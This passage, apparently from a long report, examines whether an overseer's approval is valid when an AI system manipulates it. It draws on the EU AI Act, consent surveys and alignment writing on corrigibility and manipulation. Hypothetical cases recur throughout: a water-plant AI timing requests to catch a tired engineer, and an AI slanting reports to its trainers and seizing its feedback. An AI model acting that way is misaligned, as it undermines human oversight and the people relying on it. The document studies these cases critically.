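The European Commission's 2021 draft of Article 5 of the AI Act would have banned AI systems that used subliminal techniques, or that exploited the vulnerabilities of a specific group due to age or disability, where this caused or was likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, objected that the draft had the wrong focus. The growing danger came from systems that find and exploit weaknesses in an individual's decision-making, which they can do without subliminal images. Cohen drew on the philosopher Radim Bělohrad, who holds that hidden intent makes an influence manipulative, even if its content is in plain view. In version B, the engineer can read every word of the message but cannot tell why it arrived at the end of her shift. The draft would not have covered this message, because nothing in it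 is subliminal and engineers are not a vulnerable group.

The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 is broader, as Article 5 now also covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that have the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. It must also cause significant harm to that person or to others, or be reasonably likely to. This ban has applied since February 2025. The Commission accepts in its guidelines that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it.

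An overseer can therefore be the person whose behaviour the system distorts, and harm to the people who drink the water would count. But version B probably still falls outside the ban, because the engineer might have approved the change anyway, the night stayed dry, and the plant would have breached its limits on only one such night in a hundred. A regulator would have a better case against the system's conduct over a year, after many unsafe approvals. Unlike Article 5, which depends on harm, the argument about consent depends on how the system obtained the approval. The Act can also expose a company to a fine, but it does not settle whether the engineer's approval remains valid.

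Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. She must also be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine. This last requirement comes closest to the problem in version B, but it concerns a weakness in the overseer, and the article does not mention systems that exploit such weaknesses. A lawyer could argue that oversight is not effective when the system picks the hour at which the overseer is least alert. The provider could answer that the engineer had a working "reject" button, an attached forecast and a training course on automation bias.

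No court will have to settle that argument soon, because the EU has postponed the obligations on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). A system that acts as a safety component in a city's water supply would be high-risk, but many AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, would not. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to operate largely without people.

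### Sommers's surveys on deception

American courts have often said that consent obtained by fraud is no consent at all. Sommers (2020), in *Commonsense Consent*, cites a nineteenth-century court that held that feeding someone poisoned sweets was as much a battery as forcing the poison down their throat. But courts have made exceptions, especially for sex, undercover police work and undercover journalism. Many scholars attribute the exception for sex to sexist attitudes. Sommers suspected that judges might share a more general intuition that people who are deceived still consent, and tested whether the public shares it.

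She gave American adults short stories in which one person has a "deal-breaker", a fact that would make him or her refuse. The other person knows this and lies outright about it, and the first person agrees. In one story, Ellen makes clear that she will not sleep with married men. Frank, who is married, tells her that he is single, and she agrees to sleep with him. Respondents then rated whether Ellen had consented, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much").

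| Who is deceived, and about what | Respondents | Average consent rating |
|---|---|---|
| A suspect, about what the police are searching for | 58 | 82 |
| Ellen, about whether Frank is married | 100 | 77 |
| House buyers, about termites | 48 | 73 |
| A research participant, about the purpose of the study | 51 | 73 |
| A patient, about whether his insurance covers ankle surgery | 97 | 67 |
| A woman, about the HIV status of a man who then infects her | 52 | 49 |

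In Ellen's case, 32 per cent of respondents gave the maximum score and only 12 per cent gave a score below 50. Respondents still rated Frank's behaviour 85 out of 100 for wrongness. For the ankle surgery, 66 per cent gave a score above 50. Most of these samples were small and came from an online marketplace for paid tasks, but Sommers repeated five of the stories with a nationally representative sample of 252 and again found that most respondents saw consent in each.

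To test whether respondents meant only that Ellen had said yes, Sommers gave 111 people one of two stories in which Ann agreed to sleep with Kevin. The average consent rating was 76 when Kevin lied about being married and 31 when he threatened to reveal an embarrassing secret unless Ann slept with him, although people in a pilot test had judged the lie and the threat about equally wrong. In a further study, respondents also saw less consent when Kevin had got Ann drunk than when he had lied to her. So respondents did not treat every yes as consent. One respondent who thought the deceived woman had consented wrote, "He lied to her, but didn't physically force her. He manipulated her."

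A second surgical story gave a less clear result. Sophia is about to have ankle surgery and will let the surgeon fix a bunion on her other foot only if her insurance covers it. In one version he tells her truthfully that it does not, she refuses, and he operates on the bunion anyway. In the other he lies that it does, and she agrees. The average consent rating was 8 when she refused and 42 when he deceived her. Respondents also thought the surgeon who lied deserved less punishment for operating than the one who ignored her refusal, which supports Sommers's view that people give moral weight to agreement won by a lie.

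But 42 is below the middle of the scale. Sommers also asked respondents to imagine being jurors in a battery case, defining battery as intentionally touching someone "without their authorization". Sixty per cent of those who read the version with the lie said the surgeon was guilty, against 69 per cent of those who read the version with the refusal, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Many people may therefore be more willing to say that a deceived person "consented" than that she authorised what followed. If so, lay opinion on the kind of approval that oversight needs is closer to the philosophers' than the scores for Ellen suggest. One story with 101 respondents is weak evidence for this, though.

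### Why lay opinion and philosophy diverge

Sommers rejects two possible explanations for her results. The first is that respondents blamed the victim for not checking. Some did, but they could as easily have blamed Ann for getting drunk, and fewer of them thought she had consented when she was drunk. The second is that people equate consent with wholeheartedly wanting something at the time, which a deceived person does and a blackmailed person does not. This doesn't explain why respondents treated some lies differently from others.

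Sommers concludes that people tend to think a lie defeats consent if it concerns the essence of the act, but not if it concerns something incidental. Lawyers similarly distinguish fraud about the act itself from fraud about the reasons for agreeing to it. The account risks being circular if people decide what is essential by asking whether there was consent. Sommers (2023), in *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, therefore looked for a separate measure in how people describe actions. Only one of her two linguistic tests predicted judgments of consent, which gives the theory some support but leaves open what "essence" means.

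In *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent* (2022), Joanna Demaree-Cotton and Sommers studied the autonomy of the person consenting rather than deception, using stories about sex, medicine and police entry. Respondents were less likely to regard consent as valid when the person lacked the capacity to make autonomous decisions. When the person had that capacity but did not use it, respondents' judgments stayed much the same, even if the decision was irrational and out of character.

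Lay opinion conflicts most directly here with the argument that engineered approval gives no permission. Under that argument, approval counts only if the engineer's own judgement settled the answer, whereas the respondents seem to require only that she was able to judge. In version B she was tired but competent, nobody threatened her, and she knew that she was taking a filter out of service. Most of Sommers's respondents would probably say that she consented, especially as the system told her no lies. This is only a prediction, because the stories test outright lies, threats and drink, but not selective framing, strategic timing or AI systems.

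### What a survey can show about validity

Sommers cautions that a survey measures what people think, which may differ from what is right or what the law should be. Even if most people would accept the engineer's approval in version B, they may not have considered what her approval is for. Respondents who read about Ellen and Frank are judging a private choice, and they might be stricter about an employee whose job is to catch mistakes for a city.

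The respondents did not think a yes was enough when it was obtained by blackmail. They agree with the philosophers that the way someone obtains consent can invalidate it, but disagree about whether deception does. A critic could argue that permission is a social practice, so the people who take part in it decide what counts, but that would not settle the disagreement about deception.

The surveys are more useful as evidence of how people will behave. Sommers points out that victims of fraud may not complain if they believe their consent was valid. An engineer who discovered why the request had come so late might feel that the decision was still her own and blame only herself, so she might not report the manipulation. If her manager agreed, the approval would keep its legitimacy in Weber's sense even though someone had noticed the manipulation.

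## AI designs that act only on human consent

Courts deal with tainted consent after the event, and an overseer who thinks as most of Sommers's respondents do might not complain at all. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, would rather design systems that act only on what people have knowingly agreed to and never manipulate them into agreeing. Any such system must be able to tell fair influence from unfair, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can define the difference precisely enough.

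### Demski's consent-based robot

Alignment researcher Abram Demski sketched one such design in his essay *Non-Consequentialist Cooperation?* as an alternative to value learning, in which a system learns what people value and then tries to maximize it.

Demski begins with a golem that suffers terribly all the time but says it wants to go on living. Someone who cares only about suffering would kill it, while someone who cares about its preferences would let it live. Demski's friend Andrew Forrester would also let it live, but because its life is nobody else's business. To separate this reason from a concern for preferences, Demski invents a second, confused golem. It hates every moment and would prefer to die, but it can't admit this to itself and believes that it loves life. It might discover the truth if it thought for long enough, though not any time soon. A system that served its real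 preference would kill it, but one that respected its autonomy would leave it alive. Demski says one could talk to the golem about what it wants, but not try to convince it that it wants to die.

The golem would be right if it came to believe this. Demski holds that persuasion aimed at a fixed conclusion reduces a person's autonomy even when the conclusion is true. By the same reasoning, a system that steered the engineer into approving a good filter change would still have done something wrong.

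Demski's robot acts only when it is confident that someone wants the action and understands its consequences. At first it sits still and watches its new owner, because it needs evidence from which to infer consent. It relies on prominent warnings on the packaging to make it likely that the owner accepts being watched. Once it is confident that the owner has read the instruction booklet, it takes commands. But it will not ask what a command means until the owner has agreed to such discussions, which the owner can do with a sentence suggested in the booklet. Another sentence, "Let's discuss how we can work together", permits a general conversation about the owner's needs.

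Even after the owner agrees to a first interview about chores, the robot avoids asking about their private troubles. Those questions might be the most useful ones, but few people would expect them in such an interview. The robot might not even try to coax the owner into being more open.

These rules about conversation matter most for manipulation. The engineer in version B wants the filter change and has been told the odds, so she arguably understands the consequences. But sending her a request is also an action, so the same rule applies to it. She agreed to receive proposals, not to let the system pick the hour when she is least likely to refuse one, and she would not expect it to. A system that followed Demski's rule strictly would therefore have needed her consent to that tactic, and asking for it would have made the tactic ineffective.

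### Explicit and inferred consent

The robot may infer consent as well as ask for it. If it knows that its owner likes cream in coffee, it can add the cream without asking. Demski thinks requiring explicit consent for everything is so impractical that it borders on meaningless, because the owner would have to approve every movement of the robot's arm. An explicit yes is not always enough either, since the robot should not infer consent from words spoken under duress. One commenter gave another example, website notices that treat further browsing as agreement to cookies. Demski accepts that explicit consent lowers the risk of misunderstanding, which is one reason people insist on it when the stakes are high, but he suspects a robot could lower that risk in better ways.

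Inferred consent is more troubling when the robot's owner is an overseer. If the system at the water plant could infer the engineer's approval, it could skip the request on any night when it predicted her approval with high confidence. Her will would no longer be structurally decisive, in Groll's phrase, because the system's prediction would have replaced her decision. Demski mostly uses inference more narrowly, to work out what a command reasonably covers. Once the engineer has approved resting a filter, the system can infer that she also consents to it closing the valves in the usual order.

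A person can't understand every consequence of what she approves. A robot's trip to buy bananas will slightly disturb the air, and years later this may change which city a hurricane destroys. The robot's owner can consent to the trip without knowing that. But if the robot chose its steps to set off a series of hurricanes and an economic collapse, the owner would have to consent to that separately. Demski thinks that deciding which consequences need separate consent is much like defining an "impact measure", a number for how much an action changes the world.

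He also admits that the design does not escape the main difficulty of value learning. To tell whether people have given informed consent, the robot has to infer what they believe and what they want. People aren't perfectly rational, so their behaviour is an unreliable guide to both. If the engineer says yes at the end of a twelve-hour shift, she may want the change, or she may only want to go home. To distinguish the two, the system needs a theory of when her answers express her judgement, and that theory would already contain much of an account of manipulation.

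It is also unclear whose consent the robot needs. If it respected autonomy absolutely, it could not change a baby's nappy. Nobody could get consent from all of humanity, so Demski suggests asking only the people an action affects, though he isn't sure how this would work. At the plant, the robot would still need consent from everyone who drinks the water, unless the engineer can consent on their behalf.

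### Why not leave consent to value learning?

One commenter asked why designers should build in respect for autonomy. If people value autonomy, a system that has learned their values will respect it, and if they don't, there seems to be no reason to impose it on them. Demski replied that the same argument would make corrigibility pointless. Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people who correct it. Designers want it in case value learning goes wrong, and a consent rule could protect them in the same way. The rule would also remove a value learner's incentive to change people's preferences, which may be easier than satisfying them. Demski points out that changing preferences this way usually involves fooling people, which violates their autonomy even if it scores well on the learned values. Version B is a harder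 case because the engineer has no false beliefs.

Another commenter thought informed consent might be easier to formalise than human values as a whole, but saw a disadvantage compared with corrigibility. A somewhat corrigible system would have reason to become more corrigible, because the people it serves would prefer that. A consent rule limits what a system may do but gives it no comparable reason to improve its understanding of consent.

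### Endorsement and its exploitation

In *Legitimate Deliberation*, Demski asks what could make people trust an AI's conclusions for good reasons, rather than because it is superhumanly persuasive. He uses "legitimacy" for whatever makes reasoning good. He means the word to recall legitimate government, but he uses it to describe how someone reaches a conclusion, not whether a use of power is rightful.

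He starts by defining endorsement. Alice endorses Bob's opinion about a claim X if she expects that she would adopt it on learning it. In terms of probability,

P_Alice(X | P_Bob(X) = p) = p

This means that if Alice learned that Bob gives X a probability of p, she would too. The engineer might endorse the weather service on rain without endorsing it on filters. When the service puts the chance of a storm at 30 per cent, she then does the same.

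A principle named after the philosopher Bas van Fraassen holds that people should always endorse their future opinions. Demski finds this unrealistic for humans. He wouldn't trust his memory a year from now of what he had for lunch yesterday, and nobody should trust conclusions they reach while drunk, dreaming or exhausted. He notes that courts may refuse to enforce a contract someone signed while drunk. In Version B, the engineer is in one of these states.

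Demski argues that an AI built to produce whatever people would endorse most will probably exploit a flaw in how people decide what to trust, a risk that also arises when developers train systems on human ratings. Such an AI would learn to predict endorsement and then search for the output with the highest score. Suppose it could send the engineer any of a million messages. A few thousand are clear and honest and score well, but five score even higher because they happen to play on some quirk of hers. A brief search will probably find an honest message, while a thorough one will find one of the five. More search therefore makes the result worse, and she would have little reason to trust a message if she knew how the system had picked it.

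Demski suggests that a system should at least choose randomly among the better-scoring options instead of always taking the top one. More generally, it should treat people's endorsement as an imperfect sign of legitimate reasoning, which is what they ought to endorse.

### A system that trusts all future feedback

Demski next imagines an AI that fully endorses its own future beliefs, including those that later training will give it. Its present probability for any claim then equals the average of the probabilities it expects to hold later:

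P_now(X) = E_now[P_later(X)]

Suppose the machine predicts on Tuesday that its trainers will teach it on Wednesday that it should have shut down on Tuesday. It already believes what it expects to learn, so it shuts down on Tuesday. Demski compares this to a phone call from the future, in which the trainers pass their later conclusions back to the machine.

But what the trainers conclude depends partly on what the machine does. Suppose it is deciding whether to slant its reports so that the trainers come to favour running the water plant with less spare capacity. It predicts a 95 per cent chance that the trainers will later teach it that it acted rightly if it slants the reports, and a 50 per cent chance if it reports honestly. Since it treats all future feedback as equally trustworthy, slanting the reports looks like the better plan, even if it has no hostility towards its trainers. Demski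 concludes that such an AI is not corrigible in practice, because it may manipulate people into approving of the manipulation. It may even take control of the feedback and tell itself that it was right to do so.

Demski proposes that the AI trust its future beliefs selectively, depending on how it would come to hold them. It should discount feedback it gets by manipulating people or by taking over the means of feedback. It could still predict that the trainers would praise the slanted reports, but their praise would no longer be evidence that slanting them was right. In effect, he asks the AI to apply something like Bernard Williams's critical theory principle to itself.

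This relies heavily on the AI's own judgement. If the AI wrongly decided that someone had manipulated its trainers, it would have a reason to ignore an order to shut down. Demski makes an exception to obedience for real signs of illegitimacy. In a later discussion, he accepted that the AI could mistake legitimate feedback for illegitimate, which would mean its designers had got the training wrong.

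Demski also does not expect a simple definition of legitimate reasoning. He lists dozens of features that might contribute to it, including valid logic, credible assumptions, a low rate of false positives and a fair trial, and he leaves open what counts as manipulating a human. AI systems would have to learn this gradually with people's help. Demski warns that ruling out many methods of manipulation while missing some could be catastrophic, so he hopes for a design that would let people and the AI correct its early errors together. One commenter doubted that human ideas of legitimacy could guide this process reliably, because people hold conflicting ideas that would lead to different results.

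### Corrigibility as the only goal

The ban on manipulation is part of corrigibility. Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute quotes a condition from the 2015 paper *Corrigibility* that a system "must not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers", even though most goals would give it an incentive to do so.

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose making corrigibility an AI's only goal. The system would try to empower a designated person or group, the "principal", to understand, correct and control it. Almost any other goal gives a capable system reasons to protect itself, acquire resources and resist changes to the goal. They argue that these reasons would become harmless in a system whose only goal was to stay correctable, because resisting correction would defeat that goal. They propose experiments to test the idea on models with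 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, but do not yet have results.

In an appendix, Potham and Harms explain corrigibility to a model through dozens of short stories, most with a verdict on whether the agent behaved corrigibly. In one, the principal likes to get drunk on Friday nights, which temporarily makes them worse at correcting the agent. The agent has found a drug that would remove their desire to drink. It considers giving them the drug without asking, and suspects they would later be glad, whether or not it told them. Instead it suggests they stop drinking, offers the drug and explains its reasoning. The principal refuses, as the agent had predicted, and the agent accepts this. Potham and Harms approve, because an agent that steers its principal, "even towards good ends", is not corrigible.

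The verdict does not depend on the principal's later gratitude. This is an advantage over Williams's counterfactual test, because the engineer's approval passes that test once she is grateful for having been steered. But the story relies on the distinction between counsel and manipulation without defining it. The agent explains itself "at an opportune moment", as did the system in version B, though the agent's moment was good for the principal's understanding and the system's was good for getting a yes. In another story, the agent writes a stray thought about a bird in a diary so as not to distract the principal. Even a perfectly corrigible system has to decide what to mention and when, and each choice could become a way to steer.

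The ban also protects only the principal. In another of the stories, armed men come looking for the principal, and the agent misleads them without telling an outright lie. Potham and Harms still count the agent as corrigible. If the principal at the plant were the system's supplier, the system might manipulate the engineer on the supplier's instructions and still be corrigible towards the supplier.

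### Can anyone specify the distinction?

Steven Byrnes studies the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would have a human-like breadth of ability and work somewhat like a brain. In his 2026 review, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he doubts that anyone can define manipulation precisely enough to be useful for this work. He expects such an AGI to combine goals for the world with softer motives, such as respect for social norms. An AGI with both kinds of motive could gradually shift the norms until they favoured the future it wanted. A robust ban on manipulation might prevent this.

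Byrnes traces the ordinary idea of manipulation to intuitions about free will. If Bob lies to Byrnes about what a button does and Byrnes presses it, people feel that Bob's will caused the press and Byrnes was Bob's instrument. This intuition treats a person's will as uncaused. But people's desires have causes, and an AGI that could predict people well might see them as one more system that responds to interventions. Byrnes adds that people tend to call the same kind of influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't.

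The argument about free will is weaker than it looks, because valid consent doesn't require choices without causes, only a distinction between kinds of influence. One commenter described a case of deception in terms of two parties' preferences and a false belief, without mentioning free will. Byrnes replied that he discussed free will to open readers to the possibility that a good definition might not exist. His main argument is a review of proposed definitions. He wants what alignment researchers call a "True Name", which here means a definition robust enough to build into an AI's motives without loopholes.

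| Proposal | What the AI should avoid | Byrnes's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with what the person would want if the AI did nothing | Changing what she wants | True information can also change what people want, so the rule discourages good advice |
| Compare with ideal reflection | Pushing her away from what she would conclude with unlimited time and good conditions | Reflection may have no clear or welcome result, and he does not know how to train a brain-like AGI to have such an abstract goal |
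| Be indifferent to what she ends up wanting | Choosing information in order to produce a particular desire or decision | An AI that does not care whether she understands cannot explain new and difficult ideas well |
| Limit impact | Changing her goals, because this has unusually large effects | Good advice can change her goals too |
| Learn human judgement | Influencing her in ways that people consider bad | The AI could gradually change the judgements it learns from |

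Indifference comes closest to explaining what is wrong with version B. Byrnes agrees that it fits people's intuitions well. But he thinks the most important use of AGI will be to discover and explain surprising truths, especially about the dangers of more advanced AI. For that he wants something like a disagreeable nerd who notices where people are confused and works out how to correct them. Such an AI would be trying to change people's beliefs, which can change what they want.

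One commenter suggested that an AI could aim for people to fully understand the evidence and arguments, without aiming for any particular conclusion. If they understood an argument and still dismissed it out of bias, the AI would not press further. This seems workable at the water plant. Designers could test whether the engineer knows what the change would save, how much reserve it would use and what rain would do, then reward the system for her understanding, regardless of her answer. Separating understanding from persuasion would be harder if people were still working out what future they wanted, because the AI's choice of which true facts to explain first could affect their goals.

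Another commenter proposed asking how much the outcome depends on the person being persuaded. An AI that aims to make everyone want pink ponies will tailor its arguments so that each listener ends up wanting them, whatever they were like before. With honest counsel, different people can reach different conclusions. At the plant, it would be suspicious if cautious and bold engineers approved the same proposals at the same rate, although this could also happen if the proposals were plainly good. The commenter accepted that some cases are intermediate, such as an AI that lets people lean towards ponies or mermaids and then manipulates them into fully wanting whichever they lean towards.

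Another design avoids making a manipulated person the only judge of the manipulation. One commenter, who was not confident of the details, described it as a proposal from the theory team at the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation. The AI considers the person's future selves after each action it could take, and acts only if those selves, taken together, approve. Suppose it could show someone an advertisement so persuasive that they would welcome a world full of paperclips. Most of their future selves would not have seen the advertisement. Those selves could ask an honest AI what would have happened if they had seen it, and would reject that outcome. The answer is less clear if an experience would make someone care more about cats than dogs, and depends on how much weight the AI gives to futures with and without that experience.

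Some commenters preferred to let the people affected decide what counts as manipulation. People can consent to being influenced, as they do in therapy or coaching, although a sceptic noted that some clients later feel manipulated. A user could also tell an AI to avoid anything the user would consider manipulative and to report borderline cases. A critic answered that an AI with its own aims might steer the user away from asking about those cases. The proposal's defender thought that an AI that genuinely wanted to follow the instruction would not look for ways around it. The two disagreed mainly about whether training could produce such an AI.

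### Harms's and Wentworth's replies

Harms had suggested, as a stopgap, comparing people's values with what they would be if the AI did nothing. He acknowledged that he could not formally separate good changes from bad ones, and that the rule would discourage even a conversation about the history of philosophy. Oddly, the rule would also count an AI as changing the engineer's values if it protected her from someone else's manipulation, because the comparison uses the values she would have had after being manipulated.

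In reply to Byrnes, Harms said that he does worry about an AI warping his values by telling him a series of facts. But his rule concerns terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake, and not the plans they make to get them. He had once planned to drive home through a small town until he learned that an accident had closed the road, which changed his route but not what he wanted. An AI that followed the rule could tell him that a shop was closed, but it should not tell him harrowing stories about pigs that made him care more about their suffering. Byrnes then added a note saying that his original objection might be overstated, but he still did not know how to give a brain-like AGI a goal that depended on such an abstract distinction.

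The distinction would help in only one of the engineer's cases. If the system spent two years teaching her to value a lean plant for its own sake, that might count as changing her values under Harms's rule. But in version B she wants clean water and low costs before and after the message. The system changes only her opinion of one proposal, which the rule would allow. One commenter suggested combining a rule like Harms's with honesty, so that an AI would need explicit consent to change people's preferences but could change their plans by describing its predictions accurately. "99 nights in 100" is accurate, so version B might pass that test too. Overseers mostly judge plans, so they also need protection from selective framing and timing.

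John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued that a precise notion of non-manipulation probably exists, though he called his argument "frustratingly non-constructive". A general intelligence may well solve a problem by dividing it into smaller problems and giving each to a copy of its general problem-solving process. A copy could often do its own task better by taking over another, but if copies kept doing this, the system would never solve anything complicated. Any working general intelligence must therefore have some way to stop its parts from hacking or manipulating each other. Wentworth guessed that there is a natural solution that different minds would converge on.

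Byrnes replied that human minds don't have such separate parts. Someone who needs to dry a wool sweater before going out might think of using a hot dryer, which would shrink it. But while they work on the problem, they still care, at the back of their mind, how they look. A commenter then objected that people sometimes get absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Byrnes agreed, but said people later notice the mistake and learn from it.

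Wentworth's argument is a reason to keep looking for a definition, but a definition that works inside a mind may not suit an overseer. Parts of one mind can serve a shared goal, and it may be harmless for one part to redirect another towards that goal. The engineer, by contrast, has her own authority, and the city needs her partly because the system's aims may differ from the city's.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

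Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. Under this constitution, Claude should generally put safety first when aims conflict, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic's reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. This is a strong reason against manipulating an overseer, even with good intentions. A model that manipulates an overseer into approving an action relies on its own belief that the action is good, and the overseer is supposed to check that belief.

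On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. One of the five values in the new version is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

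In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a passage relevant to the confused golem. OpenAI criticises both models that aim for immediate approval and models that privately decide what someone "really" wants. A model can warn a user who might regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision they have already made. OpenAI wants models to take the same approach to instructions from developers and OpenAI itself. At the plant, the system could use its prediction of the engineer's concerns to decide what to explain, but it would still have to wait for her answer.

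Mowshowitz also reports a new section under which models should support oversight, correction and shutdown, and make their actions easy to understand. They should flag disagreement with decisions and any evidence of misalignment or compromised oversight. This seems safer than letting a model discount feedback whenever it suspects manipulation, because people can investigate the suspicion and still correct the model.

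In earlier versions, OpenAI had also pledged not to allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation or for undermining human autonomy, and Mowshowitz says these "red line" principles are unchanged. The pledge mainly concerns how people use the models. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* comes closer to version B because it asks models to avoid "steering users with an agenda". The system at the plant has such an agenda, even if its only goal is approval.

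Both companies rely on models learning what such guidance means, much like the proposal in Byrnes's review that an AI should learn human judgement. Byrnes declined to say whether his objections apply to these companies' language models, because he works on a different kind of AI. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes and is exploring new ways to train them to understand the principles behind it.

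## Whether approval can be legitimate when the AI is far more capable

OpenAI's guidance that a model should wait for a person's answer assumes that the answer is worth having. The engineer at the water plant knows about filters and rainfall, so she can at least challenge the scheduling system's proposals. Suppose a new system replaces it and understands the plant, the weather and the engineer far better than she does. The new system may be entirely honest, but she can no longer tell its good proposals from its bad ones, even though the city still asks her to approve them.

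Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that the main theories of legitimate government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. This assumption has always been true, so nobody had to state it. Rost tests it on an imagined AI that far exceeds any person or institution at most tasks of government. A constitution confines the AI to one domain, such as checking that states comply with a treaty. People can suspend or dissolve its role, which lapses unless they renew it. Rost also assumes that the AI tries to do its job, so any remaining failures come from the gap in ability rather than from hostile goals.

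Rost's AI holds power over people, whereas the system at the plant asks the engineer for permission, so the engineer is formally in charge. But a wide enough gap in capability can put the system in charge in practice. Legislatures can safely delegate power to agencies because they can monitor the agencies, assess their work and take the power back. Rost points out that delegation stops being safe when the agent understands its supervisors much better than they understand it.

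### What Rawls, Raz and Pettit take for granted

John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if it follows a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Officials therefore owe citizens "public reasons", which people of different faiths and philosophies can all weigh. Rost objects that citizens can't weigh a justification they are unable to follow.

However, Stone and Mittelstadt explain that Rawls applied this requirement to the basic structure of society, not to decisions as detailed as a filter change, and expected reasonable people to disagree about more particular questions. They give the example of software that predicts reoffending, where someone has to weigh locking up harmless people against releasing dangerous ones. People would disagree about that even if they understood the software perfectly. So public reason might bear on whether a city may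 hand its water supply to an AI at all, but it won't settle how much spare capacity to give up for cheaper electricity, which somebody with authority has to decide.

Joseph Raz's theory of authority seems easier for a very capable AI to satisfy, because it does not require people to understand an authority's reasoning. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another's, and answers that a legitimate authority provides a service. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out two conditions for legitimacy. People must act better on the reasons they already have by following the authority than by working things out for themselves, and acting well on the matter must be more important than deciding for oneself. In Placani's example, the board of a yacht club bans inflatable slides from the marina.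 A member who wants the club to run well can obey without reviewing the arguments, since the board is better placed to weigh them.

Rost reads Raz as requiring that people can still assess the authority's record for themselves. Raz did write that an authority's legitimacy "must be knowable to its subjects". But Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, shows that other passages suggest the opposite. They allow a government to have authority over Nazis and religious extremists who will never accept that it does, and they allow people who can't fully understand a justification to rely partly on what others tell them. Kirby thinks Raz must choose. Obeying an authority is an exercise of people's own judgement if they must have reliable grounds for believing in it. Without that requirement, a government with true beliefs can rule people who reject those beliefs, but it can no longer claim to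 leave their self-reliance intact.

On the second reading, a vastly superior AI could have legitimate authority that nobody was able to recognise. This does not explain what the engineer's approval would be for, since approval is supposed to express her own judgement, though it may be a coherent theory of government. Kirby also observes that threats or manipulation can make people reliably do what they have reason to do. A theory based only on whether people end up acting well would give no grounds for objecting to a system that manipulated the engineer into approving good changes.

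Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination. A person is unfree if someone else has uncontrolled power to interfere with their choices, even if that power is never used. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI already dominates its users in this sense. Pettit thinks people can live under a state without being dominated if they share control over it equally and can effectively contest what it does. Rost argues that a far more capable AI has the power to dominate people regardless of its intentions. The usual remedy for domination by an institution is to narrow its mandate or replace its officials, but neither removes a gap in ability. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) asks for contestation "that's real rather than theatrical". A "reject" button provides little real contestation if the engineer never has an informed reason to press it.

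Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, doubts that domination by a friendly AI would be so bad. In Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI*, Luck argues that if the AI tried to leave people as free as possible and interfered only for the right reasons, any harm would not come from the loss of freedom. That may be true of such an AI, but people would first have to find out whether they had one, and an AI that was only pretending to be friendly would give them the same assurances.

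Human approval still matters when an AI knows better, because knowing better does not give anyone the right to decide. David Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". For example, a city keeps the right to make decisions about its water even if an AI would make better ones.

Estlund's point explains why the system still has to ask, but not whether the engineer can give a meaningful answer. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) holds that legitimate authority depends on people's conditional authorisation. It raises the question of who would be qualified to resist a judgement that everyone considers superintelligent. If nobody would be, people defer blindly and their authorisation is no longer conditional.

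### Reasoning nobody can read and reasoning nobody could follow

Rost distinguishes two reasons why people might not understand an AI. Its reasoning is opaque if they lack the tools to read it, an engineering problem that interpretability research may solve. It is incomprehensible if they could not follow it even with complete access. A diligent reader can follow a judge's 200-page opinion, even if it is difficult, because judge and reader think in the same way. Rost considers only incomprehensibility a structural obstacle to legitimacy, and expects it from a superintelligent AI because the AI's advantage would come from mental operations that people cannot perform.

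That expectation seems too strong, because finding an answer can be much harder than justifying it. A difficult sudoku may take hours to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute. If the system searches ten million schedules and finds one that saves electricity while keeping all four filters available, the engineer can confirm both facts without repeating the search. Rost accepts that if the problem is only opacity, the failure of public reason becomes a technical one. The harder cases are those where the justification itself is too complex, such as a risk estimate that depends on thousands of interacting causes and can't be summarized accurately.

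In such a case the system would have to simplify, and so choose what to leave out. Version B relied on choices like these. A wider capability gap gives the system more of them and leaves the engineer with no readable original to check the summary against. Even an honest system would have to leave things out, so she could not treat an omission as a sign of manipulation.

Volkov argues instead, in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025), that opacity makes rule by algorithm illegitimate only when it leads to violations of duties owed to the public. Algorithms do not seem to be bound by those duties in the way that human officials are, so Volkov thinks that standards of legitimacy made for human governments apply to algorithms with less force. Rost cites Volkov to support the distinction between opacity and incomprehensibility, but this claim counts against Rost's method of judging an AI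 by such standards. It is less of a problem for an argument about approval, because the engineer and the officials who rely on her approval are human and the standards apply to them in full.

### A sentencing score that judges could not examine

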